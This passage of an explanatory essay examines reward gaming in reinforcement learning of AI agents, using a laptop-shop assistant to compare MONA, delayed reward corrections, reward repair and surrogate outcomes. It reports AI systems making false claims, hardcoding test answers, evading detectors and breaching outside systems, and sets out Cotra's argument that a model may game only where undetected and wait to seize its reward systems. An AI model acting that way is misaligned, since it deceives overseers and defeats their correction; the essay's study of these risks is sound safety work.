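That is weak evidence of safety. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that seldom manages to put one box in the hole has little chance to put in two. MONA is also meant for gaming that the developer can't recognise, but these classifiers had to learn what camera blocking looks like. A developer with a good detector could penalise the gaming directly. The experiment does show that a method that works almost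 perfectly with perfect approval may be hard to train with learned approval.

### What MONA costs

A policy trained with MONA will not learn plans that overseers can't follow, whether those plans are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be excellent. An overseer would probably have given the move a low score, so MONA would have trained the policy not to play it.

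Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it sounds, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a panel of experts with time to think might have approved it. He proposed training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected that MONA could perform well above human level, but not as well as ordinary reinforcement learning can when the reward is right.

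There is a mathematical reason to expect some improvement over the overseer. Suppose an expert overseer's approval for an action equals the reward she would expect to collect if she took over afterwards. A policy that always chooses the best-scoring action then collects, on average, at least as much reward as she would from any starting point, because it departs from her choice only where another action scores higher. The proof assumes accurate approval and perfect optimisation.

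Single-step gaming remains. In the programming task, a model could pass its own tests with a program that listed each test input and the matching answer. Some runs did this until the penalty on long code outweighed the benefit. Flattery and the false HDMI claim are single-step gaming too. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also titled *MONA*, argue that one bad action is easier to spot than a long scheme and usually does less harm. A reader of the post worried that the policy would learn to please its judges and never get anything done. The reply was that an overseer who wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link can see the mistake at the next step and approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless.

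That argument requires steps small enough to judge. In Lindner's example, an agent works for an hour before someone assesses its approach, whereas the developer might otherwise have let it work for a day and scored the result. He would make each step as long as possible without letting the model cause catastrophic harm or set up something irreversible within it. Assessing an eight-hour job every hour takes eight judgements instead of one, and each requires a forecast.

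MONA also offers no guarantee against multi-step schemes, because the first step of a scheme may look good for unrelated reasons. Even a longer horizon does not always lead to a higher total reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A policy that maximizes reward over one step takes the first path, which totals 91. A policy that maximizes reward over two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which totals −91. A policy that counts all three steps takes the first path.

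In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of that time. They judged that developers could still detect and fix reward gaming before it did catastrophic harm, and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where the developer can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of a safety property and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

In June 2025 Lindner said the main thing missing was still a realistic demonstration. He also called ordinary RLHF "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise a chatbot one reply at a time. Heath's March 2026 paper treats the method as a research problem and calls for longer runs and richer tasks. Neither describes a released agent whose developer adopted MONA to prevent multi-step gaming.

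The reasoning behind the advice predates today's models. The exploits in GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions to METR look like early steps that set up a later gain. METR caught them, and the advice assumes that developers will catch such exploits too. But a count of detected cases can't show how many schemes go unnoticed, and MONA is meant to address the unnoticed ones.

### Before or after the outcome

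Farquhar and colleagues regard the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues as a remedy for a single-step problem, and argue that foresight approval combined with better oversight will be safer for future systems that surpass people. The two sets of experiments don't contradict each other, because the shopping assistant in Liang's study could not edit the product tables or the simulated customer's requirements, while the policy in the loan task wrote the text on which the later decision depended.

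The shop's two problems pull in opposite directions:

| | Reward before the outcome | Reward after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about the port | Lie 0.9, honest "no" 0 | Lie −0.8, honest "no" 0 |
| Note of the customer's needs | Vague 0.1, precise 0.2 | Vague 1.1, precise 0.9 |

The first row comes from the earlier example, where the customer who judged before the outcome had believed the lie. MONA allows the developer to choose a specialist with the specification sheet as the overseer instead. That specialist could reject the lie at once, but no specialist could foresee the broken hinge.

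Waiting for the outcome therefore makes most sense when people can't predict it well and the policy can't alter the evidence. A broken hinge meets both conditions, as long as the customer or the repair desk, rather than the assistant, reports it. Foresight approval works better when the policy acts many times before the outcome, can alter records or sensors along the way, and takes steps that a person can follow. An AI agent that runs a shop's stock system for a month fits that description better than a chatbot that answers one question.

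Simulating the outcome solves only part of the problem. A policy can't learn to exploit what the simulator leaves out, so it can't learn to tamper with survey emails if the simulator has none. But if the simulated evaluator also compares the laptop with the assistant's note, the vague note gets full marks in simulation too. With a perfect simulator, rewarding the simulated result of the AI's own plan creates much the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

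An advantage of simulation is that the evaluator watches the events without living through them. Filan imagined an AI that gets people's approval by using chemicals to make them feel pleasantly woozy. Lindner replied that someone who saw a simulation of herself taking the chemical and then approving would be more suspicious than someone who had already taken it. Similarly, an outside evaluator could notice that a simulated customer had stopped caring about the port only because the assistant talked her out of it.

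Whether the policy can influence the evaluator's standard matters more than whether the outcome is real. Liang and colleagues recommend keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, and the shop could extend that rule to the scoring by asking the customer to fill in a short form before the chat, then comparing the laptop with the form. If an assistant that writes vague notes finds a suitable laptop 30% of the time, its total drops from 1.1 to 0.4, below the 0.9 for one that writes precise notes. The form works with both real and simulated outcomes, but only against a scheme that the shop has thought of. MONA would also discourage schemes that the shop hasn't thought of, as long as their first steps don't look useful to the reviewer.

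The shop can use both kinds of judgement, rewarding the note by foresight approval and the recommendation by the April result. A middle course is to judge each step after seeing its immediate effect. One reply under the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues recommends this for computer-using agents, where the overseer would see, for example, the page that a click opens. This prevents many simple mistakes and leaves little time for an earlier action to spoil the evidence.

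## What does finding bad actions later and correcting their reward achieve?

The shop can reward the assistant on the night of a sale and revise the reward in April. To do so, it must keep a record of each chat, including what the assistant could look up, what it wrote, which version of the policy wrote it and what reward the chat received.

When the customer complains that her laptop has no HDMI port, an employee finds the chat, sees the false claim and replaces the five-star reward with a penalty. Many customers never complain, so the shop also checks a random sample of old chats against the specification sheets. The sample shows how common false claims are, including those nobody noticed. If 4 chats in a sample of 200 contain a false claim, the rate among all chats is roughly 2%.

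The shop can then train the policy again on the old chats with their new rewards, which makes the false replies less likely. It can also fix the reward model so that it gives low scores to later chats with the same kind of claim, even if nobody reviews them.

### How large does the correction have to be?

Suppose a gamed reply earns 1 and an honest one earns 0.6. Reviewers catch 10% of the gamed replies and change their reward to $R$. A gamed reply then earns $0.9 + 0.1R$ on average, which is less than an honest reply earns only if $R$ is below −3. Changing the reward of caught replies to 0 would still leave gamed replies with an average of 0.9.

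A correction may also count for less by the time it arrives, because the policy has changed since it wrote the reply. If reviewers catch a share $q$ of gamed replies and the correction carries a weight $w$, gaming doesn't pay when

$$1 + qw(R - 1) < 0.6, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad R < 1 - \frac{0.4}{qw}$$

With $q$ at 10% and half weight, a caught reply has to end at below −7.

| Share of gaming caught | Reward must end below (full weight) | Reward must end below (half weight) |
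|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 10% | −3 | −7 |
| 1% | −39 | −79 |

Very large penalties are risky because reviewers sometimes penalise honest replies by mistake. If they wrongly penalise 2% of honest replies while catching 10% of gamed ones, the threshold moves from −3 to −3.9. If they penalise 10% of both, gaming stays 0.36 points ahead however large the penalty is. With 2% false alarms, a penalty of −39 would reduce the average reward for an honest reply to about −0.19, so the assistant would do better to say nothing if silence earns 0.

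*hacktrace* (2026) describes a real case in which the penalty for cheating was too small. The researchers trained models to write programs and subtracted a penalty proportional to a detector's score for cheating. In one set of runs, some problems had visible tests that no honest program could pass. Programs that passed by cheating received an average detector score of 0.88, and failing programs received 0.16. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the average reward was still 0.56 for cheating, compared with −0.08 for failing. On those scores, the weight would have had to exceed about 1.4 for failing to receive a higher reward than cheating.

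In runs with a weight of 10, the share of cheating programs was 0.3% with this detector and 1.2% with an alternative called a self-report probe. But the probe also gave honest work higher suspicion scores. In another set of runs, honest programs that passed had an average score of 0.30 with the probe, a penalty of 0.6 points each, compared with 0.007 with the first detector. These penalties arrived during training, without the delay of a complaint or an audit, so the results are relevant to penalty size and detector accuracy, but not to the effect of delay.

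The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every kind of gaming equally often. Suppose they catch 30% of false claims about ports and 1% of false claims about battery life, and change the reward to −3 in both cases. Lying about ports then earns −0.2 on average, while lying about battery life earns 0.96. The correction stops the lies about ports but barely lowers the reward for lies about battery life. Training may therefore move the assistant from one to the other, and reviewers who looked only at ports would think they had solved the problem.

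### Putting the penalty on the right action

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each recorded action changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a typical reward for comparison, and the last part is the direction that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. A reward above $b$ makes the action more likely and a reward below $b$ makes it less likely. A penalty therefore discourages the gaming only if the developer attaches it to the action that earned it.

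When a bad action is discovered late, it is easy to penalize the wrong action. Suppose the customer comes back to complain, and the assistant admits that her laptop has no HDMI port. If the shop applies the penalty to this second chat, training discourages the admission, and the original lie keeps its five-star rating.

In a long task, the reviewer also has to decide which steps to correct. For example, the assistant might write a vague note of the customer's needs and later sell her an unsuitable laptop. If the reviewer penalizes the sale, ordinary reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to the note and to every harmless step in between. Harmless steps also appear in honest sales, so this noise averages out over many chats. MONA trains each step only on its own rewards, so the note would keep its old reward unless the reviewer corrected it separately.

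A correction can also bring back the incentives that MONA removes, if the employee penalises the note because of how the sale turned out. She can limit this by judging the note on the information the assistant had at the time, and by using records that the assistant couldn't change.

### Repairing the reward function

Correcting individual rewards affects only the chats that somebody reviews. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the function that produces the rewards. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), starts with a reward function that a person wrote by hand, called the proxy, and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

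$$\hat r_{t+1}(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g_t(s,a,s')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows action $a$ in situation $s$, and $t$ counts the rounds of repair. Each round has the same steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Record attempts at the task by this policy and by a reference policy, which can be an older or cruder one.
3. Have an evaluator compare pairs of complete attempts, one from each policy.
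4. Fit the correction to all the comparisons collected so far, and add it to the proxy.

The reference policy matters because a policy that has learned to game the reward may do so in every attempt, and an evaluator comparing two of them would learn little about the flaw they share.

To fit the correction, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} \;+\; \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy right}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] \;+\; \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{proxy wrong}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big]$$

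The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which is small when the repaired rewards predict the evaluator's choices. The second discourages correcting the rewards of a pair of attempts, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, that the proxy already ranked as the evaluator did. The third applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and discourages changing the reward of the attempt the evaluator preferred.

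In the shop, the proxy might give 1 to a chat with the false HDMI claim and 0.6 to an honest one, while evaluators who know about the port prefer the honest chat nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the honest chat should score ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. It scores 0.4 points lower, so the gap has to change by 2.6. The first term doesn't determine whether to raise the honest chat's score or lower the false one's. The third term favours lowering the false one's score, to about −1.6.

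This choice suits the common case in which a flawed reward function rewards some bad behaviour too highly. Raising the reward for the preferred attempt would also reward any mistakes the reference policy made in it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observed this problem when they left out the last two terms. They gradually reduce $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ between rounds, so the method can still raise rewards that were too low.

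A repaired reward function needs a smaller penalty than an occasional audit does. If it recognises every false claim about a port, giving each one a reward just under 0.6 is enough to make lying score lower on average than honesty. If it recognises only one in ten, the reward for those it catches has to drop below −3, as before. Recognition depends on the reward function's inputs. "Yes, it has HDMI" reads the same whether it is true or false, so repair won't help the shop unless the reward model also gets the specification sheet.

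Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulators with known flaws in their proxy rewards:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What a policy trained on the proxy did |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Left out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict lockdowns even when few people were infected |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Put the cost of treatment first | Saved money at the expense of the patient's health |
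| Steering self-driving cars on a highway | Rewarded average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars couldn't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counted tomatoes as watered if the agent stood at the sprinkler | Never watered them all |

The researchers compared PBRR with learning a reward function from scratch, keeping the policy close to the reference policy, and other ways of correcting the proxy. After two repairs, PBRR performed much better than every alternative in three simulators, and as well as learning from scratch in the traffic simulator. By the end, it had matched or beaten all the alternatives in every simulator, and had beaten the reference policy too. It usually needed far fewer comparisons. The other methods often got worse with more comparisons, because a small change in the reward function could cause a large change in the policy.

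They also prove that if a round of repair leaves the best policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that evaluators make no mistakes, that they compare attempts by how far each one's actions fell short of the best available, and that the repaired rewards agree with every comparison collected.

The experiments are good evidence that a few well-chosen comparisons can repair a mostly sound reward function. They are weaker evidence about human evaluators, because a computer generated all the preferences from the true reward, with some randomness. If human evaluators shared a mistake about the port, the corrected reward would contain it too. Each result is also an average of only three runs. In the insulin simulator, training a policy for longer on the repaired rewards eventually made it worse, so the repair had not removed overoptimization there.

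### Repair in language models

Repair was less successful in one experiment with language models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that, in training on counselling and creative writing, retraining the reward model on the gaming the researchers had found did not prevent more gaming. The retrained model was about as accurate as the original on ordinary test comparisons (78.61% against 78.48%), so retraining had not damaged it in any obvious way. As in the earlier experiments with ensembles, ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model resists gaming during training.

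It worked better to keep the original reward model and add separate penalties, which the method discovers and updates as the policy trains. The policy could then train for longer before quality suffered, and its replies were better and less formulaic. However, the penalties can't act until the gaming has begun. The experiments also covered only one task at a time, and a policy that works on many tasks at once may find forms of gaming that are harder to detect.

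It isn't clear why retraining the reward model failed here while PBRR worked in simulators. One possible reason is that a reward model for conversation has to recognise the same fault in thousands of wordings, whereas a blocked on-ramp looks much the same each time.

A developer can also correct the records before a model learns from them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several ways of reducing gaming in a 7-billion-parameter model first trained to imitate example solutions, some of which gamed the test. A flat penalty for detected gaming during reinforcement learning let the model's true performance recover and keep improving. Removing every gamed example before the imitation stage instead kept gaming near zero throughout the reinforcement learning that followed, but true reward levelled off at about 0.78.

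This makes old records worth reviewing even after the shop has replaced the assistant that produced them. If the next assistant learns by imitating highly rated chats, correcting the false ratings first keeps it from starting out with the old habit. Both the penalty and the filter require someone to know which examples were gamed, which is difficult when a lie looks like a good answer.

### How long discovery has taken

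On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and notified the agency responsible on 10 September. OpenAI said it found the access while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations in incidents dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest incident was at least three months old when the public learned of it, though Anthropic must have known sooner.

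Neither lag is typical of everyday gaming, since both incidents were serious and the companies had strong reasons to investigate them. But they show that a correction can arrive long after the policy has changed. A developer that updated a model every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would release about 260 versions in 54 days.

### Could late penalties teach a policy to wait?

A policy can respond to late penalties by giving up all gaming or only the gaming that people are likely to discover. Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures* that a sufficiently capable policy would do the second.

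Cotra's argument begins with three assumptions. The first is that a company tries to train the most powerful model it can. The second is that human feedback on a wide range of tasks is enough to make that model able to do scientific research by itself. The third is that the company takes only basic safety measures, which are enough to make the model behave well in everyday use. Cotra adopts the first and third assumptions to see what would happen without stronger precautions, not because she is confident that they are true.

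She infers from these that the model would understand how its training works, including the psychology of the people who set its rewards, and would play the training game, deceiving those people whenever that earned more reward. Then the company catches the model doing something plainly unacceptable, such as getting around a security measure. The company gives that action a large negative reward, searches the records for similar actions and penalises those too.

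Cotra expects that correcting rewards later would make detectable bad behaviour much rarer. But the correction changes only which actions end up with a high reward. In *Appendices*, she argues that the model would start to aim for the reward that stands "after all rewrites and revisions are over". It would then avoid bad actions that people might later discover and punish, but still take ones that they would not discover.

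The penalty formula shows the same thing. At full weight, gaming pays whenever the chance of discovery is below

$$q^* = \frac{0.4}{1 - R}$$

The chance of discovery needed to rule out gaming is 10% for a penalty of −3, 1% for −39, and 0.1% for −399. A bigger penalty rules out more kinds of gaming, but never those that nobody will discover.

The chance of discovery can change over time. An attempt to take control of the computers that store the rewards might fail today but succeed next year, when the model has more access. If it succeeded, nobody could lower the reward for the steps that led to it. Cotra concludes that penalising failed attempts would favour a patient model, one that waits until it expects to succeed. Such a model would also produce fewer warning signs in the meantime.

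Cotra's conclusion doesn't require a model that values reward for its own sake. A model with some other long-term goal could also seek a high final reward, because developers are more likely to keep and copy models that score well. But a model might instead come to care about something that is usually rewarded, such as not hurting people. Such a model would have no reason to start hurting people once nobody could edit its score. Cotra's argument is weaker here because it depends on which motives training produces, and the penalties alone don't determine that.

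Auditing old records at random is the most direct reply, because the policy can't predict which of its actions reviewers will examine. Auditing 20% of chats and recognising half of the gaming in them would catch 10% of all gaming, the figure used in the formula. The developer can also keep the records and examine them again with better tools, so to avoid detection, a policy that games today would have to predict what reviewers will be able to detect in several years.

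Later review fails if the reviewers would not recognise the gaming when they saw it. Cotra imagines a model that discovers a security flaw through knowledge of computer hardware that no person has. Even if people audited every record, they would have almost no chance of detecting the gaming until they learned what the model knew. She thinks this becomes more likely as a model does more research of its own.

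A developer can add to the uncertainty by setting traps. For instance, engineers could let the model find an apparent way to edit its own scores, then penalise it for trying to edit them and reward it for leaving them alone or asking a person. Cotra accepts that this would probably make a model less likely to attempt fraud or hacking, even in some cases where it could have got away with it. She again objects that engineers can't set a trap using a flaw they don't know about, so a model that found such a flaw could be fairly sure it wasn't a trap.

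Others hope that penalties will teach honesty in general. A model that is bad at cheating early in training gets caught often, and might develop an aversion to tricks that lasts after it has become good at them. Similarly, most adults don't steal even when they could get away with it, partly because adults caught them when they were children. Cotra doubts this comparison. A large model has learned a lot from text about the world, including how training works, before reward training starts, so it may never be naive in the way a child is. She also expects steady rewards for deception to weaken the aversion over time.

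How quickly they would do so depends on how often undetected gaming would increase the reward. If a safe opportunity to lie turns up in one chat in a thousand and gains 0.4 points, an assistant that never lies gives up an average of 0.0004 points per chat. Training may respond weakly to such a small difference, so a simple rule of always being honest could survive. If the opportunity turns up in one chat in five, the average loss is 0.08 points. Corrections that catch most gaming could therefore help honesty last, even though they can't catch all of it. This assumes that the policy learns gradually from its rewards. If it already reasons about what it can get away with, as Cotra supposes, it might exploit a rare opportunity the first time it arises.

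### What recent training results add

None of the recent experiments tests Cotra's full scenario, which involves a far more capable model than those used in the experiments. But several provide evidence on whether correcting one kind of gaming reduces other kinds.

Some results fit her expectation that the policy would switch to whatever behaviour was still rewarded. When Williams and colleagues vetoed false booking confirmations, their policy began to talk users out of booking. After Cursor started to penalise broken tool calls, its coding model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Neither policy needed to plan ahead or understand its reviewers to do this. Training against a detector can also teach a policy to evade it and keep gaming the reward.

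Other results are more encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reliably trained new policies from different random starting points with their repaired rewards, so the repair was not limited to the policy whose faults had prompted it. In *Countdown-Code*, the model trained on clean examples hardly ever gamed its reward, although it had the same opportunities as before. This suggests that a model's early habits can persist through later training, as the hopeful reply to Cotra requires. However, the researchers in that case prevented a habit of gaming from forming, and did not have to remove one by punishing the model later. The models were also small, and the researchers could measure the gaming directly.

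On Cotra's argument, a fall in detected cases is hard to interpret, because an honest policy and one that is careful to avoid detection would both produce it. The shop could learn more by training on corrections that start from complaints and keeping part of its random audit purely for measurement. If complaints dropped from 40 a month to 5 while the audit still found false claims in 2% of chats, the assistant would have learned to avoid complaints without becoming more honest. Nothing found in the chats set aside for measurement would change a reward, so they could not deter gaming, and the shop would have to use the rest of the audit for corrections.

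## What does delay cost, and can early signals stand in for late ones?

If the shop waits until April to reward a chat from January, it can find out whether the laptop suited the customer. But by then, other events have affected her satisfaction, the shop may have changed the assistant, and thousands more customers have used it.

Online platforms have the same problem whenever they change a product. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year, yet typical experiments last between three days and three months. To avoid a longer wait, platforms extrapolate from early signals, also called surrogates, which are quick measurements used in place of outcomes that take long to observe.

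### Learning from old outcomes

The later an outcome arrives, the harder it is to work out which action caused it, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose a better answer from the assistant raises a customer's satisfaction by half a point. On the day the laptop arrives, other factors give satisfaction a variance of 1, and each month adds another 1 through price cuts, software updates and accidental damage. To have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point difference, the shop needs about 63 customers for each version of the assistant on the first day and about 250 after three months. If the benefit has faded to a quarter of a point by then, the shop needs about 1,000.

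Delay also mixes together the effects of the assistant's own actions. If the customer comes back for nine more chats before April, one rating has to serve as the reward for all ten.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple rule Spotify uses to assign credit for podcast recommendations. A recommendation gets credit for a user's listening over the next 60 days only if the user clicked on it and started the show from there. The rule gives no credit when someone sees the recommendation and searches for the show the next day. When a user does start the show from the recommendation, the rule gives it full credit for weeks of listening that may be due more to a good run of episodes.

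By April the shop may have replaced the January policy several times, so its feedback is about replies that the current policy might not write. A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to the old replies that the new policy is more likely to write. The weight of a reply is the product of one ratio for each token, which is a word or part of a word:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

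Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $L$ is the length of the reply. Small differences in the probability of each token compound over the reply. For a 200-token reply, the weight is $1.01^{200}$, or about 7.3, if the new policy is 1% more likely to write each token, and about 0.13 if it is 1% less likely.

A few old replies can then dominate the update. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, a thousand old replies of 200 tokens are worth about 135 fresh ones. At 400 tokens, they are worth about 18. The developer can cap the largest weights to make training steadier, but the update then no longer fully corrects for the change in policy.

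A reward model makes timing less of a problem because people can judge at their own pace instead of keeping up with the policy's training, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues explain in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*. But a reward model trained on January's replies may score April's inaccurately. Even short delays can disrupt training that depends on fresh labels. Kaufmann and colleagues mention an early experiment in which one labeller disrupted the training run by departing from the usual schedule.

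### Harm, missing answers and money

If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 0.5% of them are harmful, a developer who takes one day to find and fix the problem lets through 5,000 harmful conversations. A developer who takes 30 days lets through 150,000.

The developer could release the new policy to 1% of users and wait for their outcomes, which would reduce the 150,000 to 1,500. But waiting also causes harm if the new policy is an improvement. If the old policy is harmful in 0.8% of conversations, keeping it for the other 99% of users for 30 days causes about 89,000 more harmful conversations than an immediate full release would. Simulated outcomes avoid this choice to the extent that they are accurate.

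People also drop out before the outcome arrives. If 60% of customers answer the April survey and a quarter of those are unhappy, the true share of unhappy customers could be anywhere from 15% to 55%, because the other 40% didn't answer. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Early measurements miss people too. Sigerson and colleagues point out that short experiments include too many very active users and can leave out anyone who doesn't use the product that week.

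The customers who do answer may have forgotten the chat. A customer who remembers only buying a laptop will rate the laptop, or perhaps the delivery, rather than the chat. The shop can show her the transcript or ask factual questions, such as whether she has had to buy an adapter.

Follow-ups also cost money. At \$5 per completed interview, following up on all of a million daily conversations would cost \$5 million a day, while following up on a random 200 would cost \$1,000. According to Sigerson and colleagues, long experiments also require engineering work to keep two versions running, and they withhold the better version from some users.

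### How delay slows learning

The theory of online learning measures the cost of delay as regret, which is how much more reward a learner would have collected by making the best single choice from the start:

$$R_n = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t(a_t)$$

Here $r_t(a)$ is the reward that choice $a$ would earn in round $t$, and $a_t$ is what the learner chose. If the shop tries several sales scripts over 100 chats and satisfies 62 customers, while the best script would have satisfied 70, its regret is 8.

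*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delay adds a limited amount to the regret in stochastic problems, where each choice's rewards come from the same distribution throughout. But it multiplies the regret in adversarial problems, where the rewards can follow any sequence, including the worst one for the learner.

Their method for stochastic problems wraps an ordinary learning algorithm, built for immediate feedback, in a system of queues. Whenever a result arrives, it joins the queue for the script that produced it. When the algorithm asks to try a script, it gets a result from that script's queue. If the queue is empty, the shop keeps using the script until a result arrives. A result from January is as informative as one from March, so the algorithm learns just as it would without delay. The extra regret comes from chats in which the shop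 repeated a poor script while it waited:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_n] \le \mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}] + \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[G_i^*]$$

$\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average result of script $i$ and that of the best script, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of results for script $i$ that are pending at once. Suppose one script satisfies 70% of customers and another 60%, the shop has 100 chats a day, and results take 30 days. The gap is 0.1 and at most 3,000 results are pending at once, so delay adds at most 300 to the regret, however long the shop runs.

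In adversarial problems, a January result may say nothing about March, so the learner can't swap results in this way. Joulani and colleagues instead run several copies of the algorithm that take turns. With a delay of $d$ rounds, $d+1$ copies are enough for each to get its result before its next turn, but each copy then learns from only one round in every $d+1$. If regret without delay is at most $c\sqrt{n}$, the total is at most

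$$(d+1)\, c\sqrt{\frac{n}{d+1}} = c\sqrt{(d+1)\,n}$$

A delay of 99 rounds therefore makes this limit ten times as high. To see why, suppose the rewards stay the same within each block of 100 rounds and change between blocks. By the time the learner can use the first result from a block, the block is over. It effectively makes one decision per block, with 100 times as much at stake and far fewer chances to learn.

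A real shop is somewhere between the two cases, because its customers and stock change but nobody arranges the changes to confuse it. These results are also upper limits on the loss from delay. Joulani and colleagues note that a loss this large has been proved unavoidable only for learners who see what every option would have earned. The shop sees only the result of the reply it gave.

The stochastic result also assumes that the length of the delay is unrelated to the outcome, which often isn't true. Customers notice a missing port within a week but a weak hinge only after several months. If the shop learns from the feedback it has so far, it will prefer laptops whose faults take longest to appear.

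### Telling "not yet" from "never"

Advertisers face this problem because they pay for adverts today that may lead to purchases, or "conversions", weeks later. The wait between click and purchase can range from milliseconds to months, according to *Display advertising* (2017). If someone clicked yesterday and hasn't bought anything, the advertiser doesn't know whether to count the click as a failure.

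*Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) describes a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo in which 58.7% of conversions happened on the first day and the rest were spread evenly over a long period. An advertiser who counted conversions after the first day as failures would estimate a true conversion rate of 10% as 5.9%. Waiting 30 days would give the right answer but leave the advertiser with a badly outdated model.

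Counting too early can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 10% of people who see laptop A eventually buy it, and 60% of those buyers buy on the first day. For laptop B, 8% eventually buy it, and 90% of those buyers buy on the first day. After one day, the conversion rate is 6% for A and 7.2% for B, so B looks better even though A eventually converts more people.

Chapelle's solution, in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), is to fit a second model that predicts the delay. If $p$ is the chance that a person ever buys and $S(e)$ is the chance that a buyer takes longer than $e$ days, then

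$$P(\text{no purchase after } e \text{ days}) = (1-p) + p\,S(e)$$

Here $1-p$ covers people who will never buy, and $pS(e)$ covers those who will buy but haven't yet. The advertiser can therefore treat an old click without a purchase as a failure and set aside a click too recent to judge. Tests on real advertising traffic showed that the model worked.

The shop could apply this to returned laptops. Suppose customers return 10% of laptops, and half of those returns take longer than ten days. A laptop still with its owner after ten days has a $0.05/0.95$, or about 5%, chance of coming back. If only one return in twenty takes longer than 30 days, the chance drops to about 0.6% by then. The shop can then give each sale a provisional reward and update it as the days pass. But the model depends on past data about how long returns take, so it won't help with a new fault that takes a year to appear.

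### Predicting late outcomes from several early ones

A late outcome may also leave other traces before it arrives. In *The Surrogate Index* (2025), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early measurements into a prediction of the late outcome and use the prediction in its place. They need two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects the early measurements $S$, and older records show how those measurements relate to the late outcome $Y$. The index is the average late outcome in the records for people with the same early measurements and background $X$:

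$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

The estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between people who got the change and people who didn't. Suppose that, in the shop's records, each extra day of use in the first week is associated with 0.05 more satisfaction in April, and asking for a refund is associated with 0.6 less. If a new assistant raises first-week use by 0.4 days and cuts refund requests by 5 percentage points, the predicted gain in April satisfaction is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.05.

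Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted them from six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using records from the other three places to build the index. The estimates were close to the real nine-year effects, and for employment the standard errors were 35% smaller. An early prediction can be more precise than the real outcome because it excludes the effects of later, unrelated events. In this case, using an early signal therefore reduces the credit assignment problem.

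The method rests on three assumptions:

| Assumption | In the shop | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | Customers get the old or new assistant at random, or the shop adjusts for the differences between them | Keen customers choose the new one |
| Surrogacy | The assistant affects April satisfaction only through the early measurements | It persuades customers to keep an unsuitable laptop past the refund deadline |
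| Comparability | Early measurements predict April satisfaction as they did in the records | The shop starts selling a different kind of laptop |

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend because the developer cannot test it without late outcomes for people in the experiment. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several past studies.

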